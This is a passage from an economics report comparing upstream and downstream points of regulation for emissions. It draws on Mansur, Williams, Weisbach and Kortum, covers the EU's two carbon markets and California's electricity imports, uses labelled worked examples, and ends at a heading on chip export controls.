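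For coal, suppose the country wants to remove 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year. Switching to low-sulphur coal costs almost nothing for the first ton, but the cost of the next ton rises by $100 with each million tons removed. Scrubbers cost $200 per ton for any amount removed. Under a charge at the smokestack, plants switch coal for the first 2 million tons, until the next ton costs $200, and use scrubbers for the other 3 million. The switching costs $200 million and the scrubbing $600 million.

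Under a charge at the mine, plants must remove all 5 million tons by switching coal. The last ton costs $500 to remove and the total cost is $1.25 billion, which is $450 million more than under a charge at the smokestack. Monitoring costs $100,000 a year for each of 1,400 mines or 1,500 smokestacks. Leakage is the same under both charges, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Invented annual cost, $ million | Refineries | Vehicles | Coal mines | Smokestacks |
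|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone abatement | 500 | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 150 | 24,400 | 140 | 150 |
| Leakage damage | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses from credits | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 24,400 | 590 | 150 |

Refineries are the better control point by such a wide margin that exhaust capture would have to save more than $23 billion a year to change the result. In the coal example, the smokestack is the better control point because regulating at the mines would save almost nothing on monitoring to offset the $450 million.

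The government could also charge the mines and give credits to plants with scrubbers. If 300 units claimed credits, it would have to monitor their smokestacks as well, at a cost of $30 million. With accurate credits, the plants would install the same scrubbers as before, and the total cost would be $170 million, only slightly more than regulating every smokestack. The case for regulating smokestacks therefore depends partly on how accurate the credits would be.

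### When the regulator misjudges the baseline

A regulator that pays a firm to reduce emissions has to estimate the baseline, which is what the firm would have emitted without the payment. The firm usually knows this better than the regulator does. Suppose the carbon price is $30 per ton and a plant would have emitted 100,000 tons, but the regulator estimates 150,000. The plant spends $2 million on equipment that cuts its emissions to 50,000 tons.

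The regulator awards credits for 100,000 tons, worth $3 million, so the plant makes a profit of $1 million. But it has cut emissions by only 50,000 tons, which is worth $1.5 million at the carbon price. Society has spent $2 million to gain $1.5 million. If other firms can use the credits in place of permits, they will emit 100,000 tons more, and total emissions will rise by 50,000 tons.

Now suppose the regulator underestimates another plant's baseline. This plant would also have emitted 100,000 tons and could cut to 50,000 for $1 million, but the regulator estimates its baseline at 70,000 tons. The plant would receive credits for only 20,000 tons, worth $600,000, if it made the cut, so it does nothing. Society loses a worthwhile reduction, although it would also have lost it under an input charge with no credits.

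These errors do not cancel out, even if the regulator's estimates are right on average, because firms with baselines that are too high tend to apply for credits, while firms with baselines that are too low tend to stay out. Economists call this adverse selection. Mansur shows that a firm makes a wasteful investment when the investment costs less than the credits are worth but more than the actual reduction is worth. As evidence of adverse selection, he cites a 1999 study by Juan-Pablo Montero of plants that joined the Acid Rain Program voluntarily.

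The problem is worst for all-or-nothing investments such as carbon capture. If a firm can make small reductions, an overgenerous regulator may pay it for doing almost nothing, which raises emissions but wastes little equipment. In another respect, credits for capture are less exposed to baseline errors, because the regulator can compare the carbon in the plant's fuel with the measured amount the plant stores. Credits for driving less or cultivating soil differently depend far more on guesses about what people would otherwise have done.

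The economist Williams (2012) notes in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"* that the difficulty extends beyond credits, since a tax or permit system aimed at a firm will also be inefficient if the regulator cannot measure that firm's emissions accurately.

### Unregulated substitutes and political exemptions

Williams also points out that a firm can use less of a regulated input without polluting less, by switching to an unregulated input that pollutes just as much. If the government charged for the sulphur in coal but not in heavy fuel oil, a plant able to burn both might switch to high-sulphur oil and emit as much as before. A charge at the smokestack would remove this incentive, because the plant would pay for the sulphur dioxide from either fuel. A tax on synthetic fertilizer would have the same weakness if it led farmers to spread manure instead.

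In Mansur's formula, this cost falls under leakage. He observes that narrowly defined products tend to have closer substitutes, so a finely targeted rule may cause more leakage. An upstream charge avoids the problem only if it covers all the inputs that could replace each other. Metcalf and Weisbach's carbon tax does this for the main fossil fuels by taxing oil, coal and gas together.

Williams adds an argument for upstream regulation that the formula leaves out. Politicians often exempt powerful industries or groups of voters. For instance, emissions rules frequently spare older cars, and the coal industry has often received lenient treatment. A charge at the refinery makes such exemptions harder to grant, since old and new cars run on the same gasoline. A regulator choosing between refineries and vehicles should therefore compare the refinery rule with the vehicle rule politicians would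 actually pass, including its exemptions.

### Monopolists in a chain

Some economists worry that if an upstream firm pays a carbon price, every firm with market power further down the chain will add a markup to it, so consumers will pay more than if the government charged only the last firm. Mansur replies that a firm with market power may pass on more or less than the full amount of a new cost, depending on the shape of demand. He also shows that, under one assumption, it makes no difference which firm is charged.

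Suppose a monopolist sells an input to a second monopolist, which turns each unit of the input into one unit of a product. Neither has any other costs, and consumers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. With no charge, the upstream firm sells the input for $50 and consumers buy 25 units at $75.

Now the government charges $20 per unit. If the upstream firm pays the charge, it raises its price to $60, and consumers buy 20 units at $80. If the downstream firm pays, it will spend less on the input, so the input price falls to $40, and consumers still buy 20 units at $80. In both cases, the upstream firm earns $800 after the charge and the downstream firm earns $400. The two monopolists raise the consumer price by only $5 in response to the $20 charge.

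In Mansur's general version, the input charge *t* and the emissions charge τ enter the final equation only through the sum *tr̄* + τ*r*, where *r̄* is the fraction of the fuel's carbon that an unregulated firm would emit. If *r* equals *r̄*, a dollar of either charge has the same effect on prices and output. Chiu, Mansley and Morgan named this the irrelevance result in a 1998 paper about where to fight the war on drugs. The result also holds when downstream firms compete with one another.

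It depends on fixed proportions, meaning that each unit of input causes a set amount of pollution that no firm can change. Gasoline in cars comes close to this. Coal in a plant that could install a scrubber does not, because a charge at the smokestack would lead the plant to lower *r* and a charge at the mine would not. AI chips don't meet the condition either, since the harm from a chip depends on what its user runs.

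Utilities are a special case because states control their electricity rates. A regulator may not let a utility charge customers for using permits it received free, even though the utility could have sold them, but would probably let it pass on a higher price for coal. Mansur therefore expects that an upstream charge might reach electricity customers more fully than a charge on power plants that hold free permits. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, state rules distorted how utilities responded to the Acid Rain Program in its early years.

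### Different links for different fuels

Williams criticizes Mansur for not drawing a firm conclusion about carbon dioxide. He argues that upstream regulation had a clear cost advantage because carbon capture was not yet economical, although cheaper capture or monitoring could change this. Large American power plants already have much of the monitoring in place, because the Acid Rain Program requires them to report their emissions of carbon dioxide as well as sulphur dioxide.

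Mansur allows for a mixed system, in which refineries pay for the carbon in motor fuel while power plants and factories pay for their own emissions. If refineries and power plants could trade permits, more of the reductions would take place where they were cheapest. The regulator would have to avoid charging twice for the same carbon, as would happen if a refinery paid for the carbon in fuel oil and a power plant paid again when it burned the oil.

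## Europe's two carbon markets

The European Union has one carbon market that regulates emitters and is preparing another that will regulate fuel suppliers. The first, the EU Emissions Trading System, opened in 2005 and requires power plants and factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The second, ETS2, is due to start in 2028 and will require suppliers of heating and road transport fuel to hold permits for the carbon in the fuel they sell.

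### Power plants and factories

The first market works much like the Acid Rain Program, with companies surrendering one permit for every ton they emit. Its cap falls by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027. The market covers around 45% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026), an Irish fact sheet.

Weisbach (2012), in *Carbon Taxation in the EU*, lists the industries that the EU's emissions trading system covered at the time: iron and steel, cement and other minerals, paper, and energy production, including refineries. Sites that burn fuel were covered only if their fuel-burning capacity exceeded 20 megawatts. About 12,000 sites qualified. The system has since added airlines and shipping companies, and Britain has left it. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 8,704 power plants and factories, 393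 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies in 2024, a total of 12,410.

Most sites on land are small, with about 56% emitting less than 25,000 tons a year. The 2,518 sites that emit at least 50,000 tons would account for about 82% of emissions from land even if every smaller site emitted the maximum for its size class. Including the small sites therefore adds a lot of paperwork but covers little more of the emissions.

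The EU deals with this partly by letting governments exempt small sites. A government can exempt a site that emits less than 25,000 tons if it uses another measure to cut the site's emissions. Since 2021 it can also exempt sites below 2,500 tons and backup units that run no more than 300 hours a year, under certain conditions. Fifteen countries reported 621 exempt sites in 2024. These sites emitted 3.5 million tons, equal to 0.3% of emissions from the sites still in the market.

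Each site needs an operating authorization and a monitoring plan approved by the national authority. It reports its emissions every year, and an independent verifier accredited by a national body checks the report. Nearly all national authorities then check every report for completeness, but they differ in how many they analyze in detail. Estonia, Norway and Poland analyze all of them, while Germany analyzes 27% and Sweden 5%. In 2024 authorities rejected only 14 verified reports from power plants and factories for breaking the rules, and nine countries fined a total of 31 operators for emitting more than their permits allowed. Compliance seems to be high, although a country that analyzes only 5% of reports in detail would miss some errors.

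### Why Europe started with large emitters

The EU first tried to introduce a carbon tax, but several attempts from the early 1990s failed because member states did not want to give Brussels the power to tax and worried about the effect on their economies. Unlike a permit market, an EU tax needs the consent of every member state. That helps explain why Europe chose permits, but not why it required factories rather than fuel suppliers to hold them.

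European countries already taxed motor fuel heavily, which is one explanation for leaving transport out of the market, but Metcalf and Weisbach don't find it a good reason. Those taxes were presumably meant to pay for other costs of driving, so a carbon price should come on top of them. If part of the fuel tax was meant for carbon, governments could have lowered the tax by that amount and brought transport into the market.

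Governments had a reason to avoid this swap. They were giving permits away, so they would have lost fuel tax revenue without gaining any from permits. Metcalf and Weisbach point out that the loss would have been small. At the permit price of the time, about €13, permits would have added about 15 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline, while fuel taxes in rich countries other than the United States averaged $2.30 a gallon. Auctioning a modest share of the permits would have recovered the lost revenue.

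Existing taxes are an even weaker explanation for leaving out home heating. Weisbach reports that the EU's minimum fuel taxes, per ton of carbon dioxide, were €159 for gasoline but only €5 for natural gas used in heating and €3 for household coal. Some countries charged more than the minimum, but few of them taxed coal at all.

Free permits may also have helped win industry's support. In the first two trading periods, from 2005 to 2012, governments gave nearly all permits to the sites that had to surrender them. A steel mill that received permits for most of its emissions had less reason to oppose the cap. If refineries and gas suppliers had received the permits instead, the mill would have paid more for fuel and got nothing in return. Cramton and Kerr had warned in the 1990s that demands for free permits could push a carbon market downstream. Europe's experience is consistent with that warning,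 but it does not prove that free permits were the reason Europe chose a downstream market.

Industry still receives many permits free. In 2024 the EU auctioned about 593 million general permits and gave away about 497 million. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed continuing free permits after 2030 for companies that carry out plans to cut emissions, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému ETS 2*.

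### The cost of leaving sectors out

Metcalf and Weisbach object that regulating individual sites increases the number of participants and makes it hard to cover the whole economy. Governments tried to cut emissions from transport, farms and buildings in other ways, such as fuel economy standards and building codes. Weisbach shows why this raises costs with an example of two countries, Rich and Poor, that each emit 100 units. They agree to cut their combined emissions by 100 units, with Rich cutting 70 and Poor 30 because Rich can better afford it.

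If one permit market covered everything, Rich would buy permits from Poor until each country cut 50 units, the cheapest split when their costs are the same. Poor would still benefit by selling 20 permits. If the market instead covered only half of each economy, and each country made half of its required cut there, each would cut 25 units within the market. Outside it, they couldn't trade, so Rich would have to cut 35 units and Poor 15.

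Suppose the first unit a country cuts outside the market costs €1, the second €2, and so on. Cutting 35 units costs Rich €630 and cutting 15 costs Poor €120, for a total of €750. If each cut 25 units instead, the same total reduction in emissions would cost €650, or €100 less.

In 2011 the Commission proposed a tax of €20 per ton on most fuel used outside the market. The tax would have put a carbon price on about 80% of EU emissions, but the member states never adopted it. Weisbach preferred to expand the permit market, because a tax alongside the market would create two carbon prices and two sets of rules.

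### Fuel suppliers from 2028

ETS2, which EU lawmakers created in 2023, covers fuel for buildings, road transport and some additional uses, mainly in smaller industry. The law requires permits from the companies that sell the fuel. Requiring them from each driver and each household with a boiler would have meant monitoring many millions of people. The fuel companies are generally the ones that already owe excise duty and must keep sales records for the tax authorities, so the carbon rule can reuse an existing system, as with American severance taxes on gas.

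The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* describes ETS2 as applying "upstream". The label is relative here too, since a fuel distributor is upstream of a car but downstream of a refinery. Europe probably has many more distributors than refineries, so ETS2 will need more participants than a permit system for refineries would, but far fewer than a system for drivers.

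The share of emissions that ETS2 will cover is less certain. Reccessary's *EU agrees to weaken 2040 climate target, push ETS2 launch to 2028* reports that the two markets together will cover 75%. Subtracting the first market's 45% leaves about 30% for ETS2, but this is rough because the two numbers come from different sources.

Since 1 January 2025, fuel suppliers have had to hold an authorization and monitor and report the emissions from their fuel, but they do not yet have to surrender permits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026), a law of 11 March 2026 that mainly sets the EU's climate target for 2040, postponed the market's operation by a year, until 2028. The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026) calculates that suppliers will first have to surrender permits by 31 May 2029, for their 2028 emissions.

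The law was still in force at the start of December 2026, but several governments wanted to change it. In October, EU leaders asked the Commission to reassess the market's effects but left the start date unchanged. In late November, the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked the Commission to delay the market's start until 2030. Climate ministers from eight countries, including Germany, Spain and Sweden, wrote to oppose any delay, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). Spain's government approved the transposition of the EU rules into Spanish law in November, according to its environment ministry.

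| | First market | ETS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who surrenders permits | Power plants, factories, airlines, shipping companies | Suppliers of fuel for heating, road transport and some smaller industry |
| Share of EU emissions | About 45% | Roughly 30%, by subtraction |
| Reporting | Site's own emissions, under an approved plan, with an independent verifier | Emissions from the fuel sold |
| How permits are issued | Auctions and free permits | Auctions only |
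| Position in December 2026 | Trading since 2005 | Reporting since 2025; trading due in 2028 |

Although the obligation falls on suppliers, voters can still see the price because suppliers will probably pass on much of the cost. The EU plans a fund for vulnerable households and other groups, which the Commission expects to raise at least €86.7 billion between 2026 and 2032. EU lawmakers also agreed in 2026 that the EU could release 40 million extra permits, up from 20 million, when the price exceeds €45 per ton in 2020 prices. The price could keep rising after the extra permits ran out, although some coverage, including ČT24's, calls this measure a price ceiling.

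Williams argued that an upstream charge makes it harder to exempt particular groups. ETS2 partly fits his argument, because the governments that object are asking to delay it for everyone. But carbon taxes on fuel have not always been broad. Metcalf and Weisbach report that Norway's tax covered only about 64% of the country's carbon dioxide, and they cite the economist Nicholas Stern's view that exemptions for industries facing foreign competition weakened its effect.

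### Avoiding two charges on the same fuel

When one market regulates fuel users and another regulates fuel suppliers, some fuel could need permits twice. Suppose a gas company sells gas that will release 60,000 tons of carbon dioxide from homes and 40,000 tons from a cement plant in the first market. The plant must surrender 40,000 permits for its emissions. If the gas company also surrendered permits for all 100,000 tons and passed on the cost, the plant would pay both carbon prices. At €65 per ton in the first market and €45 in ETS2, it would pay €110 per ton.

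The 2023 law avoids this double charge by making suppliers identify who will burn their fuel. The gas company would owe 60,000 permits, and the plant would owe the rest. When a supplier cannot separate the two uses, the law provides for compensating the customer that has paid twice. The EU therefore needs the same kind of information about fuel users that American tax designers would need to grant credits for asphalt or captured carbon.

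This requirement also limits how far upstream the second market can go. Weisbach argued that a carbon tax operating next to the permit market would have to sit in the middle of the supply chain. A mine operator or oil importer may not know whether its fuel will end up in a power plant that already holds permits or in a home furnace. A distributor that sells directly to the plant usually does. If Europe had one market for all fuel, this information would not be needed, and the carbon price could be collected at refineries and mines, where collection is cheapest.

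### What the markets cost to run

Some Swedish firms pay the country's carbon tax on fuel and also belong to the EU market. The economists Jessica Coria and Jūratė Jaraitė compared these firms' costs under the two systems and found that they spent less on monitoring, reporting and verification under the tax. Because the comparison covers the same firms under both systems, differences in size or management cannot easily explain the gap.

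The finding supports the case for charging fuel, but the two systems differ in more than the point of obligation. Firms in the EU market must pay for an independent verifier every year, while firms that pay a fuel tax file a tax return. Part of the saving may come from using a tax rather than a market, and Europe could have reduced the difference by simplifying the market's reporting rules.

Government fees are another partial measure of cost. Fifteen countries charged fees to power plants and factories in 2024. Approval of an authorization or monitoring plan cost €19.30 in Poland and €9,301 in Northern Ireland. Denmark charged each site €6,874 a year. A fee of that size would come to €1.23 per ton for a site that emits 5,600 tons, about the average for the exempt sites, and a little over one cent per ton for a site that emits 500,000 tons. Auction revenue in 2024 averaged about €65 per permit,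 so the fee would add almost 2% to the small site's cost per ton and almost nothing to the large one's.

The full cost to a small site is higher than these fees, which leave out staff time, meters and verifiers. Those costs also rise much more slowly than emissions, because a site with one boiler needs a monitoring plan and a verifier just as a large power plant does.

The administrative argument for upstream regulation is therefore stronger for small emitters than for large ones. The first market needs more than 12,000 participants to cover 45% of EU emissions, while Tsai estimates that about 1,200 collection points could cover 76% of American emissions. Europe's market is inefficient by that standard, but it has operated since 2005. Administrative costs for its largest sites are probably tiny compared with the value of their permits. The market also gives large plants a reason to capture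 carbon.

For cars and boilers, Europe effectively accepted the administrative argument for regulating upstream when it put the obligation on suppliers. It is too early to tell from ETS2 how much administrative work this saves, because suppliers have only reported emissions so far. A count of suppliers would also not reveal the difficulty of tracing who burns the fuel, which may be the hardest part of their task.

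### A simulation of upstream and downstream rules

The two approaches might differ in more than administrative cost. *Regulation at the source?* (Foramitti, Savin and van den Bergh, 2021) uses a computer model to study how each affects prices and emissions. The model contains 30 fuel suppliers and 30 manufacturers that burn fuel to make goods. Firms follow simple rules, such as raising their profit margin when their market share grows and adopting cleaner technology when it costs less than the fuel and emissions it would save. They do not know the future or calculate the best possible strategy.

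The researchers compared seven scenarios. One had no climate policy, and the other six used a tax, tradable permits or an equal percentage cut for every firm, imposed on either suppliers or manufacturers. Each run lasted 200 rounds of roughly a month each, and the policy tightened over 100 of them. The researchers repeated the experiment 64,000 times with different assumptions and set each policy to reach the same emissions target.

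When they covered every firm, upstream and downstream policies led to similar output and similar prices for goods. But upstream policies made fuel more expensive, while downstream policies reduced demand for fuel, so its price stayed near or below the level without any policy.

In the simulation, an upstream tax could also reach the target at a lower rate, because suppliers added their profit margin to the tax and manufacturers then added their own. If each firm adds 10% to its costs, a $10 tax on the supplier raises the price of the final product by $12.10, while the same tax on the manufacturer raises it by $11. In Mansur's example of two monopolists, it made no difference which one paid, because those firms choose the most profitable price instead of adding a percentage to their costs. Neither pricing assumption will fit every industry.

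The choice of control point mattered more for the equal percentage cut. Applying the cut to manufacturers did little to shift sales towards the cleaner ones, because it restricted clean and dirty firms alike. The cut raised the price of fuel when it was applied to suppliers instead, which hurt manufacturers that used a lot of fuel and helped their cleaner competitors.

The simulation cannot test the administrative argument because it has the same number of firms at both levels and omits the cost of monitoring them. It also omits end-of-pipe abatement, the main advantage of regulating emitters. The researchers did not fit the model to a real country, and they present it as a way to find possible effects rather than to predict their size.

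In a second set of runs, the policies covered only 30 to 70% of firms. Total emissions were slightly lower under upstream policies, because more expensive fuel also encouraged unregulated manufacturers to use less of it. Under downstream policies, those manufacturers could buy cheap fuel that regulated firms no longer wanted. Both kinds of policy cut emissions largely by driving regulated firms out of the market. Foramitti and colleagues also cite a study of Norway that reached the opposite conclusion about upstream rules, because buyers could easily replace Norwegian fuel with fuel from elsewhere.

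## Emissions that move abroad when fuel or electricity is regulated

In the simulation by Foramitti and colleagues, downstream rules made fuel cheaper for firms the rules didn't cover, and upstream rules made it more expensive. Both effects also occur between countries, because they trade oil, coal and gas. In 1997 the US Senate resolved unanimously that the country should not sign a climate agreement that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones.

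Economists usually express leakage as a percentage. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tons at home and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tons, leakage is 20%. Weisbach and Kortum, in *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, report that most studies estimate it at 5 to 30% when rich countries adopt a carbon price that cuts world emissions by about 10%. They expect it to be much higher in energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition, such as steel.

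Some leakage occurs because factories move abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals. The rest occurs because a carbon price at home changes the price of fuel everywhere.

### Taxing the burning of fuel or its extraction

Most carbon prices charge for fuel that factories and power plants burn inside a country. Weisbach and Kortum call this a production tax. Firms buy less fuel, so its world price falls and people in other countries burn more. An extraction tax, on fuel taken out of the ground inside the country, raises the world price because domestic wells and mines produce less. People abroad then burn less, but owners of foreign oil fields pump more, which Weisbach and Kortum call extraction leakage.

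Suppose the world consists of two identical regions that trade oil freely. At $50 a barrel, each extracts and burns 50 million barrels a day. For each $1 rise in price, each region burns 1 million fewer barrels a day and extracts 1 million more. One region then introduces a tax of $20 a barrel, charged on burning oil, on extracting it, or half on each.

| Invented oil market, million barrels a day | No tax | $20 on burning | $20 on extraction | $10 on each |
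|---|---|---|---|---|
| World price per barrel | $50 | $45 | $55 | $50 |
| Burned in the taxing region | 50 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Burned elsewhere | 50 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Extracted in the taxing region | 50 | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Extracted elsewhere | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| World total | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cost to the world, $ million a day | 0 | 150 | 150 | 100 |

All three taxes cut the world total by 10 million barrels. Under the tax on burning, people in the taxing region give up 15 million barrels and people elsewhere burn 5 million more, so leakage is 33%. The cost in the last row excludes the climate benefit and the tax revenue, which only changes hands. The cost is higher under the tax on burning because people in the taxing region give up oil worth as much as $65 a barrel to them, while people elsewhere burn extra oil worth less than $50 a barrel to them. Splitting the tax leaves the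 world price unchanged, so people outside the taxing region have no reason to change their behavior, and the same reduction costs a third less.

An equal split is best here only because foreign drillers and foreign users respond equally to price. In Weisbach and Kortum's general rule, the two rates add up to the harm from a ton of emissions, and each rate is inversely proportional to the foreign response it causes. If foreign drillers responded three times as strongly as foreign users, the best split of the $20 would be $5 on extraction and $15 on burning.

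The government could collect both parts of the tax upstream. In the example, domestic drillers would pay $20 on every barrel, importers would pay $10, and exporters would get $10 back. Oil burned at home would then be taxed $20 if it came from a domestic well and $10 if it came from abroad, while exported oil would be taxed $10. These are the same amounts that a $10 tax on extraction and a $10 tax on burning would produce. If importers instead paid $20 and exporters got $20 back, the whole tax would fall on burning, even though drillers sent most of the money to the government.

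Recent carbon tax bills in Congress use that second arrangement. Collecting a tax upstream therefore does not make it an extraction tax, and leakage depends on the tax rates on fuel at the border. Weisbach and Kortum point out that the government could turn such a bill into a combined tax by lowering the border rate.

The usual proposal for limiting leakage is to tax imported goods for the emissions that went into making them. Weisbach and Kortum find that in most studies this reduces leakage by only about a third, because it still lowers the world price of fuel. Most proposals also cover only materials such as steel, because officials cannot trace the carbon in complex goods. A foreign company could therefore avoid the charge by exporting cars instead of steel.

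### How much the combination might achieve

Weisbach and Kortum tested their proposal in a model in which only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax carbon. At a cost of 4% of OECD residents' consumption of goods, a production tax cut world emissions by about 7%. Taxing imported goods and refunding the tax on exported ones raised the reduction to 9.5%, while combining production and extraction taxes cut emissions by 15%.

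The gain depends on how much fuel the taxing countries extract. In a later version of the model, Kortum and Weisbach (2025), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, found that the EU acting alone could hardly reduce world emissions, because it extracts so little. A joint policy with the United States would be much more effective, because the two together extract more than five times as much as the EU alone. If China joined the OECD countries, the best policy would achieve about two-thirds of the reduction that a worldwide coalition would, assuming that a ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage.

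The result also depends on how readily foreign producers expand. The main estimate, from data on oil deposits, is that foreign producers extract 5% more when the price rises by 10%. The alternative estimate is 20%, because a review of other research suggested responses of about that size for American coal, gas and gasoline. With the higher figure, an extraction tax on its own worked poorly, and adding one to a consumption tax made little difference. Both versions of the model treat fossil fuel as a single product with one world price, which fits oil better than coal or gas.

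Mansur's rule is to regulate, all else equal, the link in the supply chain where unregulated foreign supply responds least to price. Burning a barrel of crude oil releases about 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide, so if each ton does $30 of damage, each extra barrel burned does about $13. Suppose a charge on refineries led foreign refineries to sell 20 million more barrels a year, and a charge on wells led foreign wells to sell 5 million more. Leakage would then do about $258 million of damage a year under the refinery charge and about $65 million under the well charge.

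The rule does not imply that regulating upstream links always causes less leakage. A country with few wells of its own might raise the price of crude only slightly, while foreign refineries with spare capacity could replace its gasoline within weeks. The rule also covers only foreign suppliers of the regulated product, whereas Weisbach and Kortum's analysis includes foreign buyers of fuel as well.

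### California's imported electricity

Electricity generation can shift across a state border as soon as prices change, because the power lines are already there. California buys much of its power from other western states. A 2006 law required the state to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, and officials had to decide who should be responsible for emissions from electricity.

*Upstream vs. Downstream CO2 Trading* (Hobbs, Bushnell and Wolak, 2010) describes five ways the state could regulate CO2 emissions from electricity. The state could make electricity retailers buy a mix of power that meets an emissions target. It could require permits from power plants, as the Acid Rain Program does, from the companies that supply plants with fuel, or from the first company to sell power in the state. It could also rely on other measures, such as a minimum share of renewable energy.

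A rule that covered only power plants in California would risk leakage, because a gas plant in the state might run less to avoid the cost of permits while a coal plant in another state ran more to replace it. California therefore regulates the first seller, which it calls the "first deliverer". This is the power plant for electricity generated in California and the importer for electricity brought into the state. Importers must hold permits for the emissions from generating the electricity they bring in.

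Once importers have to pay for emissions, they have a reason to reshuffle their purchases. Suppose a utility in a neighboring state owns a coal plant and a hydroelectric dam, each generating 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It sells the coal power to California and uses the hydropower at home. The coal plant emits one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so at $30 per ton, the importer needs $300 million worth of permits a year. If the utility switches the two, the importer needs no permits. California's recorded emissions fall by 10 million tons a year, but total emissions don't change because both plants run as before.

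Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation, which Hobbs co-wrote, of a carbon market that included California but not its neighbors. In the simulation, reshuffling canceled nearly all the apparent reductions under any system that tried to assign emissions to imports. Combined leakage and reshuffling were the same whether certain versions of the rule applied to retailers, power plants or first sellers. The simulation predates the opening of California's market in 2013, so it does not measure what importers have done since.

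California's regulations prohibit resource shuffling, which means arranging electricity deliveries to claim credit for emission reductions that have not happened. State guidance lists several kinds of transaction that don't count as shuffling. When an importer cannot identify the plant that generated its power, the state has long assumed emissions of about 0.43 tons per megawatt-hour, roughly those of a gas plant. This stops importers from reporting unidentified power as clean, but it also lets them pay less for the emissions from coal power by not naming the plant.

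The ban is difficult to enforce because the state has to judge which power an importer would have bought without the carbon price. Mansur describes the same baseline problem for credits. Hobbs and colleagues noted in 2010 that proposals to limit reshuffling were among the most controversial and legally vulnerable parts of such systems.

### Charging retailers instead of power plants

Supporters of regulating electricity retailers claimed it would cover imports, cost consumers less and encourage more energy saving. Reshuffling undermines the claim about imports. Hobbs and colleagues tested the other two claims with a model of a single hour in a market with no imports.

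In their example, consumers need 2,000 megawatt-hours and emissions cannot exceed 1,100 tons. Wind or hydropower costs nothing to run but can supply only 500 megawatt-hours. Gas power costs $80 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.6 tons, while coal power costs $40 and emits one ton. The cheapest way to stay within the limit is to use all 500 megawatt-hours of clean power, 1,000 of gas power and 500 of coal power.

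If the rule applies to the retailer, it pays $140 per megawatt-hour for clean power, $80 for gas and $40 for coal, or $170,000 in total. If power plants must buy permits at auction, a permit costs $100 and all power sells for $140. The retailer then pays $280,000, but consumers receive the $110,000 that the auction raises, so their net cost is again $170,000. The owner of the clean plant earns $70,000 either way. Under both systems, the retailer saves $140 when its customers use one megawatt-hour less, so it has the same financial incentive to promote energy saving.

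The two systems differ in how well they work with the electricity market. California's grid operator runs an auction in which all power sells at one price, whichever plant it comes from. A retailer that has to account for the emissions of each plant it buys from would avoid this auction, and so would clean plants hoping for a higher price. With fewer bids, the auction would become less competitive and the operator would have less electricity to call on in an emergency.

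Some proposals kept the retailer rule but let plants sell certificates for their emissions separately from their power. Hobbs and colleagues showed that these proposals were equivalent to giving power plants free permits in proportion to their output, with extra paperwork for retailers. These free permits lower the price of power. In a second example, electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour when plants buy all their permits at auction, and $55 or $40 under two versions of free permits. Consumers pay $55 in all three cases after accounting for permits. A neighboring state's plants would have less reason to export to California at $55 than at $100, so how the government distributes permits can affect leakage even when the regulated firms are the same.

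Hobbs and colleagues recommended the first-seller rule, with permits for in-state plants and estimates of the emissions from imports. Their proof of equivalence is persuasive for a closed market, but they assumed that consumers buy the same amount at any price and that no company has market power. They also left out imports, the main reason California had considered regulating retailers. They acknowledged that their analysis fits best if the other western states join the market. Sellers would then have fewer places to send dirty power through reshuffling.

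### A treaty to limit extraction

If taxing extraction can offset the leakage from taxing use, an agreement to extract less could do the same. Geir Asheim and eight other economists in Norway proposed such a treaty in *Science* in 2019 to supplement the Paris Agreement, under which countries mostly promise to cut their own emissions. They summarize the argument in Atlas of Science's *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply-side climate policies*. Rich producers would first stop exploring for fossil fuels in areas such as the Arctic, then invite other producers to pledge limits on exploration and extraction.

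The economists expect higher fuel prices to reduce leakage and make clean technology more profitable, even in countries with no climate policy. They also describe the treaty as insurance. If the Paris Agreement succeeds, demand for fuel will be so low that the deposits covered by the treaty would have stayed in the ground anyway, so the treaty will cost producers little. If the agreement fails, the treaty will cost them more but will also do more for the climate.

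They also argue that fuel producers might support the treaty because they would earn more on each barrel they still sold. In the invented oil market, extraction costs rise steadily from almost nothing for the cheapest barrel to $50 for the last one. If one region's producers agree to cut extraction from 50 million barrels a day to 35 million, the world price rises to $55. Their daily profit increases from $1,250 million to about $1,313 million because the higher price more than makes up for the lost sales.

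Countries outside the treaty would extract more, which in this example adds 5 million barrels and cancels a third of the members' cut. If their extraction were three times as responsive to price, the price would rise only to $53 and their increase would be 9 million barrels, cancelling 60% of the cut. The members' profit would then fall slightly below its original level, so the treaty would appeal less to producers and do less for the climate.

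According to the proposal, a treaty works better with more members, but its advantages don't require every country to join. Fæhn, Hagem and Lindholt studied how Norway, an oil exporter, could reduce global emissions by acting at home, and found that most of the reduction should come from extracting less. A country with little oil or coal could not do the same. Treaty members could also pay owners abroad to leave the deposits that are most expensive to extract in the ground, since those would be the next ones worth opening if the price rose.

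Asheim and Harstad (2026) argue in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* that a climate treaty gives members a reason to leave if it only reduces their demand for fuel. The price of fuel falls, and a country that leaves can buy as much of it as it likes. Limiting supply as well keeps the price from falling and makes leaving less attractive. By the same reasoning, a treaty that only limited supply would tempt members with large reserves to leave and sell at the higher price. Asheim and Harstad conclude that the most robust treaty balances the two kinds of policy.

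## Export controls on chip factories and packagers

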